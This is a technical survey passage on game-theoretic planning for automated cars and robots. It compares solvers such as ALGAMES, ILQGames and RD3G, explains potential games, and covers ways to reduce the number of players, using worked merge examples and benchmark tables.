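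| Players | Merge, ALGAMES | Merge, ILQGames | Intersection, ALGAMES | Intersection, ILQGames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 104 | 50 | 752 |
| 3 | 89 | 197 | 116 | 362 |
| 4 | 860 | 705 | 509 | 1,905 |

ALGAMES was faster in every case except the merge with four cars. ILQGames needed a penalty ten times larger in the two-player and four-player intersections, which slowed it down, and it sometimes oscillated without converging. ALGAMES used the same settings throughout, which is an advantage on the road, where nobody can retune a solver for each new scene.

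A second test compared ALGAMES and ILQGames on a three-vehicle merge, with the starting state perturbed 1,000 times by up to 1 m in position, 3% in speed and 2.5° in heading. ALGAMES failed to converge five times and took 110 ms on average, while ILQGames failed three times and took 350 ms. ALGAMES fails because its first guess has the cars coasting without control, so they can drive through one another. The search then gets stuck with the cars overlapping, because separating them would require a large detour across the edge of the road.

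Le Cleac'h and colleagues also replanned continuously, with three players, 40 time steps and a 3 s horizon. Updates averaged 14 ms in the merge and 15 ms at the intersection, or 69 and 66 plans a second. The standard deviations were 72 ms and 66 ms, several times the averages, so a few updates must have taken far longer. A moving car has to be safe during those slow updates too, and the average does not show how long they take.

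Replanning also made up for a wrong assumption about a pedestrian in one simulation. The car planned as if the pedestrian would leave the crossing before it arrived, but the pedestrian walked much more slowly than that, in a straight line, without reacting to anyone. The car slowed down and moved aside, although it never corrected its estimate of the pedestrian's preferred speed.

### Faster solvers for more cars

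A collision-avoidance constraint applies to every pair of cars at every time step. Two cars form one pair and eight form 28, so the number of constraints grows faster than the number of cars. At any moment, most pairs are far apart. RD3G, the 2024 solver by Zhang and Tsiotras, keeps multipliers only for the constraints that its current guess violates or just meets. It handles the others with a barrier, a cost that rises steeply as two cars approach the limit. Solving the linear system in each Newton step takes most of the computing time, and having fewer multipliers makes that system smaller.

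They tested it on a merge from the right lane into the left, with 20 time steps and random starting states. Times are in milliseconds, averaged over those of the 100 runs that converged.

| Solver | 2 cars | 3 cars | 4 cars | 5 cars | 6 cars | 7 cars | 8 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RD3G | 18 | 29 | 83 | 137 | 226 | 339 | 430 |
| ALGAMES | 48 | 95 | 198 | 366 | 653 | 1,103 | 1,833 |
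| ILQGames | 324 | 505 | 657 | 829 | 1,037 | 2,253 | did not converge |

With three cars, RD3G converged in 91% of runs and ILQGames in only 37%, although ILQGames almost never failed in the 1,000-start test. The starting states probably explain much of the difference between ILQGames's two results, since Le Cleac'h and colleagues slightly varied one sensible layout, while Zhang and Tsiotras drew the states at random. Convergence rates therefore depend on the test as much as on the solver. So do run times, which is why ALGAMES appears to need 860 ms for a four-car merge in one comparison and 198 ms in the other.

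*Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery* (Zhang and Tsiotras, 2026) presents an interior-point solver that is more than four times faster than earlier Newton solvers. It gives each limit h ≤ 0 a slack variable s > 0, with h + s = 0, and softens the either-or conditions with a shrinking number τ, as the feedback Stackelberg solver does. The slack lets the search begin from a guess in which the cars overlap, where ALGAMES failed. Newton's method can converge to any point where the slopes are zero, including one where some driver's cost is at a maximum in one direction. The solver therefore alters the curvature in each Newton step, which pushes the search away from many such points. Slightly fewer runs converge, but more of them end at a true local equilibrium.

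As cars are added, a smaller share of runs converges and a smaller share ends at an equilibrium. In the physical tests, the planner runs two searches side by side in case one starts from a bad guess. One starts with no control, and the other starts with a simple steering controller that ignores the other cars. Zhang and Tsiotras avoid starting from the previous plan, which worked for the robot among pedestrians. They found that in a tight race, a search that starts there may keep producing plans that squeeze through a closing gap and never find the way round.

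Zhang and Tsiotras (2026) test another solver in *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games*, again with 20 time steps. A game with two cars has 240 unknown states and controls and 240 constraints, while a game with eight has 960 and 2,880. A single search often ended at a point that failed their curvature test for a local equilibrium, especially in large merges. With up to ten random starting guesses, they found a point that passed in every game with two to seven cars and in 98% of games with eight. The extra searches take more time unless the planner has enough processors to run them in parallel.

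The search can also be done without slopes. Naidja, Rahal and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving*, score a pair of plans by adding up how much each driver could gain by switching to another permitted plan. The score is zero only at an equilibrium. In the original merge, the two predict-then-plan speeds of 0.67 and 2 m/s score 1.48, because A could save 1.33 and B 0.15 by replying to the other's actual speed. Their solver looks for a score of zero with particle swarm optimisation. Each particle in the swarm is a candidate pair of plans, which moves partly towards the best pair it has found and partly towards the best pair any particle has found.

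The method compares whole plans rather than slopes, so it can handle jagged costs and can in principle find large improvements as well as small ones. But it tests only a random sample of alternatives, so a score of zero means that no sampled plan was better. Across 100 runs for each setting, it took an average of 20 ms with 50 candidate plans per driver and 49 ms with 160.

Naidja and colleagues then tested the planner in a Renault Zoé on a closed track, where it met a human-driven car at an intersection without traffic lights. Both cars were turning left. In one run, the Zoé slowed to about 2 m/s and crossed after the human had cleared the shared area. In the other, it crossed first, while the human was still well short of the intersection. These are the most realistic tests of any solver in this family, but in both runs one car had left the shared area before the other arrived, so they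 give little evidence of how the planner handles a contested gap.

### How many cars a planner can handle

The physical tests give the best indication of what runs in real time today.

| Solver | Who took part | Time per plan |
|---|---|---|
| ILQGames | A small robot and two people on foot | under 50 ms |
| RD3G | Two miniature race cars | about 35 ms |
| Inertia-corrected Newton | Four miniature race cars | typically under 130 ms |
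| Interior-point | Six miniature race cars | 120 ms on average |
| Particle swarm | A full-sized automated car and a human driver | under 50 ms |

For open-loop games with general cost functions and a hard no-collision rule, the practical limit is therefore about four to six cars. Solvers can handle eight in simulation, but they take longer and fail more often. *PDO-Split* (Zhang, Guan and Tsiotras, 2026) planned for eight miniature race cars in under 200 ms, but its method requires the players' shared interests to outweigh their conflicts. Feedback rules take more computation. Three players are feasible with soft penalties, but with hard constraints the three-car freeway example took seconds to solve.

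In some respects, these tests overstate what the solvers can do. Most of the Newton solvers plan only 20 steps ahead, or 2 s at 0.1 s per step, which is less than many merges take. In the four-car and six-car races, one planner computed the paths of all the cars, so no car had to infer another's objective or which equilibrium it had chosen. However, Zhang and Tsiotras ran their benchmarks on a desktop processor from 2017, and a newer one would raise the limit somewhat.

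Faster hardware will not remove the difficulty of adding more cars. Naidja and colleagues stopped at two players because each extra driver adds dimensions to the swarm's search space and a collision constraint with every car already there. The number of collision constraints grows in the same way for the Newton solvers. Zhang and Tsiotras expect large groups to need a different formulation, in which each car interacts only with its neighbours or several computers share the work.

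## Rewriting the game as a single optimisation problem

General solvers slow down with every added car because each driver has a separate cost function, and the solver must satisfy every driver's optimality conditions at once. In some games, called potential games, a single function can replace all of those cost functions. The planner minimises this function as if steering one large vehicle, and the result is an equilibrium. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley set out the theory in 1996, and roboticists have recently used it to plan for cars, drones and wheeled robots.

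### One function for both drivers

Suppose one driver changes plan while the other does not. A function P of both plans is an exact potential if it always changes by the same amount as that driver's own cost. For driver A, this means that

JA(uA, uB) − JA(vA, uB) = P(uA, uB) − P(vA, uB)

for any two plans uA and vA and any plan uB. Driver B has the matching condition.

There is a simple test for whether a potential exists. If it does, JA and P have the same slope with respect to uA, and JB and P have the same slope with respect to uB. Differentiating the first slope with respect to uB and the second with respect to uA gives the same second derivative of P, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. The costs must therefore satisfy

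∂²JA/∂uA∂uB = ∂²JB/∂uB∂uA

at every pair of plans. For smooth costs the converse also holds, so passing the test guarantees a potential. With more than two cars, every pair has to pass.

In the one-decision merge, both sides equal −2. A potential is

P = x'² − 8uA − 8uB + 2uA² + 2uB², where x' = 2 + uA − uB.

Its slopes in uA and uB are 2x' − 8 + 4uA and −2x' − 8 + 4uB, the same as the slopes of JA in uA and JB in uB. Both are zero at the Nash speeds, uA = 1.5 and uB = 2.5. The next table starts with both drivers holding their speed.

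| Change | Change in JA | Change in JB | Change in P |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone adds 2/3 m/s | −1.33 | +8.44 | −1.33 |
| B alone adds 2 m/s | +12 | −12 | −12 |
| Both add 1 m/s | +2 | +2 | −12 |

When one driver moves, P follows that driver's cost exactly. When both speed up together, both costs rise and P falls, so a low value of P does not mean that the drivers are doing well. Rewriting the costs explains this:

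JA = P + 16uB − 2uB²

JB = P + 32 + 16uA − 2uA².

The extra terms in A's cost depend only on B's speed, so they raise A's cost without affecting A's choice, and P leaves them out. The sum of the two costs includes them, so minimising it gives the joint plan of −2/3 and 2/3 m/s. Minimising P gives the same result as the race, even though it chooses both speeds together as a cooperative plan would.

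The version of the merge in which best replies cycled forever fails the test. There, JB = 12x' − 1.5x'² + 2uB², so the second derivatives are −2 for A and 3 for B.

### Which driving costs have a potential

In a typical driving cost, every term except closeness is private, meaning it depends only on the driver's own car. *Potential iLQR* (Kavuncu, Yaraneri and Mehr, 2021) showed that the game has a potential if each car's motion depends only on its own controls and the two drivers in each pair have the same penalty for coming close to each other. The penalty may differ between pairs. The potential P is then the sum of every driver's private terms plus each pair's closeness term, counted once.

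The sum of the drivers' costs would count each closeness term twice, because the term appears in both drivers' costs. At the equilibrium, the cars therefore leave each other less room than a central planner minimising that sum would choose.

Drivers with unequal regard for a collision fail the exact test. If A weights closeness by cA and B by cB, their second derivatives differ in the ratio cA to cB. For two cars, Bhatt, Jia and Mehr (2023), in *Strategic Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Domains*, repair this by rescaling. Multiplying a driver's whole cost by a positive number changes none of that driver's choices, so they scale the two costs until the closeness terms match:

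P = cB × (A's private terms) + cA × (B's private terms) + cA cB × closeness.

This is a weighted potential. If A is the more cautious driver, A's private terms have relatively less weight in P, so A gives way more. The same method works in the merge if B's cost puts 50% more weight on the lead than before, so that JB = 1.5(x' + 4)² + 2uB². Dividing B's cost by 1.5 gives a potential whose minimum is at 1.78 m/s for A and 3.33 m/s for B.

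With three or more cars, one set of scale factors has to work for every pair. Bhatt and colleagues identify two patterns where it does. In one, each driver is equally wary of everyone else, though some drivers are warier than others. In the other, everybody gives a particular vehicle, such as a truck, the same extra room. But suppose A is twice as wary of B as B is of A, B is twice as wary of C as C is of B, and C is twice as wary of A as A is of C. Then A's scale factor would have to be half of B's, B's half of C's, and C's half of A's, which is impossible.

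Racing for position is harder to fit into this form. Suppose A's cost includes −f(x') and B's includes f(x'), so that B loses whatever A gains from a longer lead. The second derivatives are then f″ and −f″, which match only if f is a straight line. The condition therefore holds when the reward is proportional to the lead in metres, because A's own progress is then a private term and B's progress is beyond A's control. This is why the merge has a potential, although the drivers disagree about who should go first. The condition fails when the reward is for being in front, because the value of that reward rises steeply as the cars draw level and then flattens.

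Blocking also can't be rewritten as a single optimisation problem. The leader wants to match the sideways position of the car behind, while the car behind wants their positions to differ. The mixed second derivatives of their costs therefore have opposite signs, and multiplying either cost by a positive factor can't make them equal.

Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari (2026), in *A Data-Driven Structural Decomposition of Dynamic Games via Best Response Maps*, object that the potential structure is restrictive and doesn't generally fit competitive games. This criticism is fair for racing, but less so for ordinary traffic. Even the small example they use to illustrate their own method has this structure, since each player has a private goal and both incur the same penalty for the wrong separation.

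### From N problems to one

Suppose a set of plans minimises P among all the combinations that the no-collision rule permits. No driver can lower P by switching to another permitted plan, so no driver can lower their own cost either. The plans are therefore a generalised Nash equilibrium. So an equilibrium in definite plans exists whenever P has a minimum, whereas games in general need not have such an equilibrium.

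The planner now solves one control problem, with one costate for the joint state instead of one for each driver. With four state variables per car, Pontryagin's conditions for N cars consist of 8N differential equations instead of 4N(N + 1), which is 24 instead of 48 for three cars and 80 instead of 440 for ten. Having a single objective also lets the planner check whether each step reduces P and shorten the step if it doesn't, whereas ILQGames has no such measure of progress.

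Minimising P finds only some of the equilibria. These are three of the generalised Nash equilibria in the merge where the cars must end at least 4 m apart.

| Equilibrium | uA, uB | P | JA | JB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first, B holds speed | 2, 0 | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| A first, lowest P for that order | 3, 1 | 4 | 18 | 66 |
| B first, lowest P for that order | −1, 5 | 36 | 66 | 50 |

The minimum of P is at 3 and 1 m/s, the same point that the shared multiplier λ selected in the previous section. At 2 and 0, neither driver can lower P alone, but P falls if both speed up together. The proof in *Efficient Constrained Multi-Agent Trajectory Optimization using Dynamic Potential Games* (Bhatt, Jia and Mehr, 2022) gives every player the same multiplier on the shared constraint, so the method misses equilibria in which one driver does more than the other to keep the cars apart. A local optimiser may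 also stop at the point in the third row if its first guess has B in front.

P is the sum of the drivers' costs when each car's cost depends only on its own motion and the cars interact only through a hard no-collision rule, the case covered in Bhatt and colleagues' 2022 paper. Minimising P then gives the plan that a central controller would choose. This plan is an equilibrium because no driver can do better by changing only their own plan without breaking the rule. An outcome where a pushy driver holds speed and the other does all the avoiding can also be an equilibrium, but minimising P will not predict it.

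Nearly all of these planners also use open-loop plans. When one optimiser controls every car, it has no reactions to account for. In the merge with a second decision halfway, minimising P therefore still gives speeds of 1.5 and 2.5 m/s throughout, whereas the feedback equilibrium starts at 1.23 and 2.10 m/s.

### How much faster the planners are

Kavuncu and colleagues minimise P with the iterative linear-quadratic regulator, the single-robot method that ILQGames extends to several players. The regulator's computation per step grows as n³, where n is the size of the joint state, compared with up to N³n³ for ILQGames. Bhatt and colleagues added hard constraints in a 2023 planner, which they compared with ALGAMES and with PATH, a general-purpose solver for either-or conditions.

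| Test | Potential-based planner | General solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Three vehicles at an intersection, 5 s horizon, 1,000 random starts | 14 ms | ILQGames 89 ms |
| Four robots swapping corners of a 3 m square, 200 random starts | 26 ms | PATH 248 ms, ALGAMES 577 ms |

The 26 ms average has a standard deviation of 34 ms, so some plans took much longer. PATH failed to converge from 11 of the 200 starts, and its average excludes those runs. Both tests use the cost structure that the potential method requires, so they measure the benefit of that structure only in games that have it.

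Bhatt and colleagues also flew two small drones carrying a half-metre rod past two people walking across a room. They planned the drones' motion 0.5 s ahead, assuming that the people's destinations were known and that the people would make way for the drones too. Bhatt and colleagues concede that the method would not work well if people's costs differed drastically from the assumed ones. For games without a potential, Kavuncu and colleagues suggest using the potential-game solution as the first guess for a general solver.

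*RAPID* (Jia, Bhatt and Mehr, 2023) fits racing into this framework with costs that reward each racer for progress along the track and for staying close to every rival. The closeness term makes a leader block and a follower catch up, and because both racers in a pair share the same term, the game has an exact potential. A drone using the planner overtook and blocked rivals that planned without game theory. However, the closeness term models those rivals unrealistically, because a racer stuck behind a blocker doesn't want to stay close to it. P also adds up everyone's progress, so if only one racer fits through a gap, minimising P tends to favour the order that is best for the group.

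### Trying every way round

A single objective still leaves open who passes whom, because P has a separate local minimum for each way the cars can get past one another. An optimiser converges to the nearest one. *MultiNash-PF* (2024) searches for several of these local equilibria at once with a particle filter, a method that keeps many random candidates and concentrates on the promising ones. *Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation* (Imran, Peters and colleagues, 2026) explicitly lists the ways the cars can pass.

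Two paths with the same start and end belong to the same homotopy class if one can bend gradually into the other without touching an obstacle. Going to the left of a parked car and going to its right are different classes. At each planning step, the planner works as follows:

1. For each robot, treat the others as fixed discs and build a graph of routes that pass them on either side.
2. Label every route by how it goes round each of the other robots (clockwise, counterclockwise or straight past), and keep the shortest route with each label.
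3. Combine the robots' routes in every possible way. Score each combination by path length, smoothness and crowding, and keep the best few.
4. For each combination kept, minimise the potential under constraints that hold every robot to its chosen side.
5. Choose the cheapest result, with a penalty for changing sides since the last step.

In the merge, this means minimising P with A in front, which gives 4, and with B in front, which gives 36, then choosing the first order.

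The quick score in step 3 has to rank the best combination high enough to be kept, because the planner never solves the ones it discards. Imran and colleagues checked this by solving every combination in 100 simulations each for three, four and five robots. The quick score always ranked the best combination in the top 3, 8 and 22 respectively. One five-robot scene had 270 combinations, so the filter can save most of the work.

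With three simulated robots, the method finished in 16.1 s on average, compared with 17.7 s for an ordinary potential game. The average minimum distance between robots rose from 2.06 m to 2.53 m, and paths were about 3% longer. In a test with two real robots and a pedestrian who moved unpredictably, the planner found another route, while the ordinary potential game's solver crashed.

The computing time per planning step, in milliseconds, grows as follows.

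| Robots | Listing routes | Filtering combinations | Solving the games | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 0.35 | 28 | 44 |
| 4 | 20 | 1.5 | 52 | 74 |
| 5 | 30 | 21 | 181 | 232 |
| 6 | 337 | 624 | 308 | 1,269 |

Listing and filtering account for about three quarters of the increase in computing time from three robots to six, and nearly all of their increase comes with the sixth robot. With up to five robots, solving the games takes longer than listing and filtering. A faster version of the solver cuts the three-robot total to 22 ms but still takes 1,144 ms for six, because it doesn't speed up the listing. The six-robot total has a standard deviation of 2,047 ms, so some steps must take several seconds. With time steps of 0.1 s, only the three- and four-robot versions typically finish within one step.

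These robots moved at no more than 0.55 m/s on an open floor, where they could pass on either side. Lanes rule out many of the classes for cars, but the number of possible merging orders still multiplies with each added car. The potential makes each candidate quick to solve and gives a consistent way to compare candidates, but it doesn't reduce their number.

### Games that are almost potential

If no exact potential exists, an approximate one may be good enough. Suppose that whenever one driver changes plan, the change in P is within α of the change in that driver's cost. At the minimum of P, no change of plan lowers P, so no driver can cut its cost by more than α by changing plan alone. In the merge where B weights the lead 50% more heavily, minimising the original P would still give 1.5 and 2.5 m/s. A could not then lower its cost by changing plan, but B could cut its cost from 50 to 48.2.

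*α-RACER* (Kalaria, Maheshwari and Sastry, 2024) applies this idea to races in which each car tries to gain ground on the others at every step. Each car follows a driving rule with five adjustable numbers. Two set how closely and how fast it follows the ideal racing line, and three shape its swerves to overtake or block. Before the race, the method learns an approximate potential from simulated races. During the race, a car looks up the five numbers that are best for the current state under that potential.

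These rules respond to the other cars, so the method avoids the open-loop limitation. It also uses a realistic tyre model, and in most cases it beat opponents trained by self-play or computed by iterated best response in simulated three-car races. But the approximate equilibrium holds only among rules of this form. In the simulator, a near-collision also only slows the cars, with the one in front losing half its speed and the one behind losing two thirds.

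*PDO-Split*, the 2026 solver by Zhang and colleagues, finds an exact local equilibrium without constructing a potential. It applies to games in which the drivers' shared incentives outweigh their conflicts. The merge where B minds the lead 50% more shows how it works. Setting both drivers' slopes to zero gives

6uA − 2uB = 4

−3uA + 7uB = 18.

In a game with an exact potential, the coefficients −2 and −3 would be equal, by the test above. *PDO-Split* replaces both with their average, −2.5, and treats the leftover, 0.5 in one equation and −0.5 in the other, as a correction. It solves the symmetric equations first, then moves the correction to the right-hand side, using the latest speeds, and solves again. The results run

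(2.04, 3.30), (1.79, 3.36), (1.78, 3.33),

and the last pair matches the equilibrium to two decimal places. Each round divides the error by about 12 on average.

For realistic games, the solver does this within every Newton step, on a matrix that also contains the dynamics and the collision constraints. A symmetric matrix takes less computation to factorise, and the solver can reuse one factorisation for all the rounds. Each round multiplies the error by γ, the size of the conflict relative to the shared part, which is about 0.08 in this merge. If γ is below 1, the rounds converge to the exact Newton step, but the whole search can still fail from a bad starting point.

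Zhang and colleagues measured an average γ of 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ for a six-car merge in which the gaps were too small for the cars to merge safely without changing speed. The average for racing was 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, about 5,000 times larger but still tiny. In the physical test, the solver computed a 20-step plan for eight miniature race cars in under 200 ms, and a separate controller in each car followed it. The simulated benchmarks took longer because they started with the cars packed close together.

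The low values of γ depend on the cost functions as well as on the traffic. The merging cost includes only a small reward for staying ahead. The racing cost rewards a car's own progress and speed, with the no-collision rule as the main link between cars. Blocking and overtaking still appeared, because a car can take up space that another needs. The tests therefore provide little evidence about games in which drivers directly oppose each other. In the merge with cycling best replies, γ is 1.04, and the correction rounds diverge.

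## Reducing the number of players

An automated car at a busy intersection may have two dozen cars, cyclists and pedestrians in view, far more than the eight cars that the fastest general solvers can handle. Most of these road users barely affect what the car should do next. Leaving them out of the game can save more time than using a faster solver on the full game, but every rule for choosing whom to leave out assumes something about how people drive.

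### One neighbour at a time

The simplest rule is to play a separate two-player game against each neighbour. A car with nine neighbours then solves nine two-player games instead of one ten-player game. The games may give different answers, so the planner must combine them, usually by choosing the most cautious one.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*, use pairwise games to simulate intersections that have no signals or signs. In each pair, one car leads and the other follows. Right-of-way rules, applied in this order, decide which:

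1. If both cars are already in the intersection, the one closer to its exit leads.
2. Otherwise, the one closer to its entrance leads.
3. If the cars are level and come from adjacent roads, the one on the right leads.
4. If the cars are still tied, one going straight leads one that is turning.

The two roles work as in the model by He and colleagues, with a cautious follower and a leader that assumes this caution. A car with several neighbours scores each possible action against each neighbour separately, then takes the action whose lowest score is highest. The computation for each car grows only linearly with the number of cars.

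The pairwise solutions can each be sensible but useless when combined. Suppose three cars reach a four-way intersection at the same moment. Car A comes from the south and car B from the east, both going straight, while car C comes from the north and turns left. Each path crosses the other two.

| Pair | Deciding rule | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | B is on A's right | B |
| B and C | C is on B's right | C |
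| C and A | They face each other; A goes straight and C turns | A |

Each of the three cars has to give way to one of the others, so the most cautious choice for each is to wait, which leaves all three stopped.

The decomposition causes this deadlock. Suppose that waiting costs 5, crossing alone costs nothing and a collision costs 100. If all three cars wait, any one of them could cut its cost from 5 to 0 by going, so all three waiting is not an equilibrium of the three-player game. That game has three pure-strategy equilibria, in each of which one car goes while the other two wait. Solving the full game would get a car moving, but the drivers would still have to settle on which one, and the right-of-way rules give none of them priority.

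Human drivers usually break a deadlock by edging forward, and simulated cars can do the same. In the model by Li and colleagues, when all the cars in conflict have stopped and none plans to move, a car may make a probing move if it would not hit the others while they stand still. In one test, eight cars reached a symmetrical intersection at the same time and all stopped. One then probed and crossed, and the rest followed in clockwise order.

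Other simulations use chance to break deadlocks. *Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection* (2019) notes that deterministic rules alone cannot rule out deadlock, and has a stuck car accelerate with probability 0.25 at each step. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Decision Making for Multiple Vehicles at Roundabout* (2019) uses a probability of 0.5, except when one car is waiting to enter and another is already inside. Under either rule, two cars may start at once. If three stopped cars decide independently, the first step in which any car moves involves two or more cars 27% of the time with a probability of 0.25, and 57% of the time with 0.5. The lower probability adds little waiting, since the first car moves after 1.7 steps on average instead of 1.1.

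Li and colleagues tested their model in 100 random simulations for each combination of three, four or five roads and two to ten cars. A run succeeded if every car got through within 60 s without a collision. At three-way and four-way intersections, every run succeeded with two or four cars, and more than 90% did with up to ten. Five-way intersections were harder, with a success rate of 84% for ten cars. With six cars at a four-way intersection, about 3% of runs failed, compared with almost half for an earlier method in which each car chose only between stopping and going. Most collisions happened when two or more cars probed at the same time. Every car used the same model, so the results measure only how the model performs among copies of itself.

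Pairwise games can also make a car wait unnecessarily. *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that reaches an intersection after another car, which is waiting for a pedestrian to cross. The second car could go at once, because the first will not move for several seconds. But the game between the two cars leaves out the pedestrian, so its solution is for the second car to yield.

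In the three-car merge, pairwise games instead underestimate how much B speeds up. B wants to pass A and stay ahead of C. It adds 2.5 m/s in a game against A alone and 1.5 m/s in a game against C alone. In the full game it adds 3.2 m/s, because both aims give it reason to speed up and their effects accumulate. Choosing one of the two pairwise answers therefore cannot give the full-game speed. If B takes the lower answer, 1.5 m/s, while the others play their equilibrium speeds, its cost rises from 44.5 to 56.1.

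Separate games work better when a car needs only one of them to turn out well. The lane-change controller by Zhang (2019) plays a game for each of several gaps while the car signals. If one driver refuses to make room, that rules out only one gap, whereas at an intersection a car must avoid everyone whose path it crosses.

### Choosing who matters

A second approach keeps the multiplayer game but admits only the road users who matter most. Liu and colleagues choose them with an interaction graph. The ego vehicle's direct neighbours are those whose paths cross its own within the intersection. Second-level neighbours are those whose paths cross a direct neighbour's path, and so on outwards. At every decision, the planner does the following:

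1. Group road users who are moving along parallel paths, such as several pedestrians on one crossing.
2. Represent each group by the member whose arrival time at the conflict point is closest to the ego vehicle's.
3. Build the graph, and include as many complete levels as the processor can handle in the time available.
4. Solve a game in which every included player either goes or yields.

With N players the game has 2ᴺ outcomes. In one example, grouping and two levels of neighbours reduce 26 players to four, which cuts the number of outcomes from about 67 million to 16. If some direct neighbours don't influence one another, the planner can shrink the game further by solving a separate game for each independent branch of the graph and taking the most cautious answer. For example, a six-player game with 64 outcomes may split into two three-player games and a two-player game, with 20 outcomes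 in total. Like pairwise methods, this splits the game into smaller ones, but it separates only players who don't interact, so three cars in a cycle would all stay in one game. In simulations with nine or ten vehicles, a decision took less than 10 ms.

The three-car merge shows why distant levels matter less. B is A's direct neighbour, and C is B's direct neighbour and A's second-level neighbour. If A leaves C out, it adds 1.5 m/s instead of 1.73, and its cost rises by less than 1% when the others play their equilibrium speeds. If B leaves C out, it adds 2.5 m/s instead of 3.2, and its cost rises by about 4%.

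Liu and colleagues prove that the ego vehicle stays safe when it ignores distant levels, because the game always includes every road user whose path crosses its own. The proof assumes that the payoffs make the equilibrium decision safe, which is the hard part. In their own simulation, a car whose payoff rewarded only first come, first served drove into another car that had ignored its turn. Once the payoff also compared arrival times, the car stopped. The final payoff adds a bonus for going when a direct neighbour looks likely to be held up by somebody else. This removes unnecessary waiting, but it also lets the ego vehicle accept a smaller safety margin based on a prediction. For example, a neighbour expected to wait for a pedestrian may go after all if the pedestrian steps back onto the kerb.

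Grouping carries a similar risk. A car that slows down to avoid the pedestrian it is most likely to hit may arrive just as the next one steps out. Rebuilding the graph every few milliseconds helps if the car can still stop in time.

### Learning whom to include

Simpler selection rules include every road user within a set distance, or a fixed number of the nearest ones. Qiu, Ouano and colleagues (2025), in *A Player Selection Network for Scalable Game-Theoretic Prediction and Planning*, object that a distance threshold needs retuning for each setting. A fixed number may leave out someone important in a crowd and include someone irrelevant on an empty road. Some finer methods rank players by how strongly they affect the ego agent's cost, but these often require the other players' controls, which a car cannot observe directly.

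One alternative is a neural network that takes everyone's recent movements as input and gives each other player a number between 0 and 1. During training, this number multiplies the penalty for coming close to that player. A solver computes the resulting equilibrium and its derivatives, which the training algorithm uses to determine how each number should change. Training favors low cost for the ego agent, few players, and numbers close to 0 or 1. In use, the planner includes only players whose number is above 0.5, so it doesn't search the possible subsets, of which there are 512 with nine other players.

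The following averages come from simulated agents who cross an open space towards known goals. The player counts include the ego agent.

| Agents present | Selection method | Players in the game | Minimum distance to another agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Everyone | 4 | 0.850 m |
| 4 | Learned | 1.32 | 0.797 m |
| 4 | Within 1 m | 1.20 | 0.786 m |
| 10 | Everyone | 10 | 0.568 m |
| 10 | Learned | 2.75 | 0.504 m |
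| 10 | Within 1.5 m | 2.29 | 0.477 m |

With ten agents, the learned game has about a quarter as many players as the full one. The solver's work per step grows with the cube of the number of players, so the smaller game reduces that work by a factor of nearly 50, but the agents pass about 11% closer to one another. The advantage over the plain distance rule is less certain, since it is less than 3 cm with ten agents and the standard errors are as large as 4 cm. With four agents, the learned game contains only 0.32 other players on average, so the ego agent usually plans as if it were alone.

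Qiu and colleagues also used the network to predict the movements of recorded pedestrians in groups of ten. It did about as well as the distance rule, and its average error was lower than the full game's. People may attend to only a few others, in which case a full equilibrium overestimates how much they reason. In a test with 20 agents, the planner first discarded all but the nearest ten, because the network takes a fixed number of inputs.

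None of these tests involved cars. The simulated agents can move sideways, and the game penalizes closeness but doesn't forbid it. The ego agent's cost also omits excluded players. A car could instead treat them as moving obstacles with a fixed forecast, as an ordinary planner would, and solve the game only with the few players likely to react.

### Limited reasoning

Level-k reasoning keeps every player but does not require their plans to agree. A level-0 driver follows some simple rule, such as holding speed in the two-car merge. A level-1 driver gives the best reply to level-0 drivers, a level-2 driver gives the best reply to level-1 drivers, and so on.

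| Level | A's extra speed (m/s) | B's extra speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 2.44 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.50 | 2.50 |

Level 1 is the predict-then-plan method. In this example the higher levels approach the equilibrium, and three levels take only three easy calculations per driver. In other games the higher levels may not approach it. In the version of the merge where best replies cycle, A chooses 0.67, 2.67, 2 and 0 m/s at levels one to four, and then the sequence repeats. The equilibrium speed is 1.33 m/s. A level-k planner always produces an answer, but the answer may depend heavily on the level the designer assumes.

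At the three-car intersection, if level-0 drivers go, then level-1 drivers wait for them, and level-2 drivers go because they expect everyone else to wait. Three level-1 drivers therefore deadlock, and three level-2 drivers collide. The cars get through safely only if the drivers happen to reason at suitably different levels.

In the method of Li and colleagues, the automated car estimates the level of every other driver. Their level-0 driver treats all other cars as stationary obstacles, so it drives aggressively, as if nobody else will enter the gap. The automated car keeps a probability for each possible level of every other driver, much as Sadigh's planner did for attentive and distracted drivers. After every time step, it raises the probability of the level whose predicted acceleration was closest to the real one, then picks the action with the best expected reward over all combinations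 of levels. With three possible levels, there are nine combinations for three cars and 19,683 for ten, so this adaptive version saves less computation than it seems to in crowded scenes.

They tested it with three cars at a four-way intersection. In one run, an adaptive level-k car was turning left and met two cars that used the pairwise leader–follower model. The one on its right had priority over it but was giving way to the third car. The adaptive car wrongly inferred from this that the driver was generally timid, and went first. With only two cars, this mistake could not have happened, because the other driver would have had nobody else to wait for.

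### Splitting lane changes from accelerations

On a motorway, part of the difficulty is that each car chooses both a lane and an acceleration. Lane choices are discrete, so a gradient-based solver can't adjust them gradually. In *Game theoretic approach for predictive lane-changing and car-following control*, Wang, Hoogendoorn and colleagues (2015) formulate the two choices together as a differential game, then break it into a finite number of sub-problems and solve each with an iterative algorithm based on Pontryagin's principle. Each car decides based on how it expects the others to behave, and replans over a receding horizon.

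Such a split can reduce the number of lane sequences to consider. Suppose each car on a two-lane road may change lanes at most once during a ten-step plan. It then has 11 possible lane sequences, one for each step at which it could change lanes and one for staying in its lane. Once a sequence is fixed, only the accelerations remain to be chosen, and they vary smoothly. Three cars planning jointly have 1,331 combinations of sequences, but if each plans against the expected behaviour of the other two, there are 33 sequences in total.

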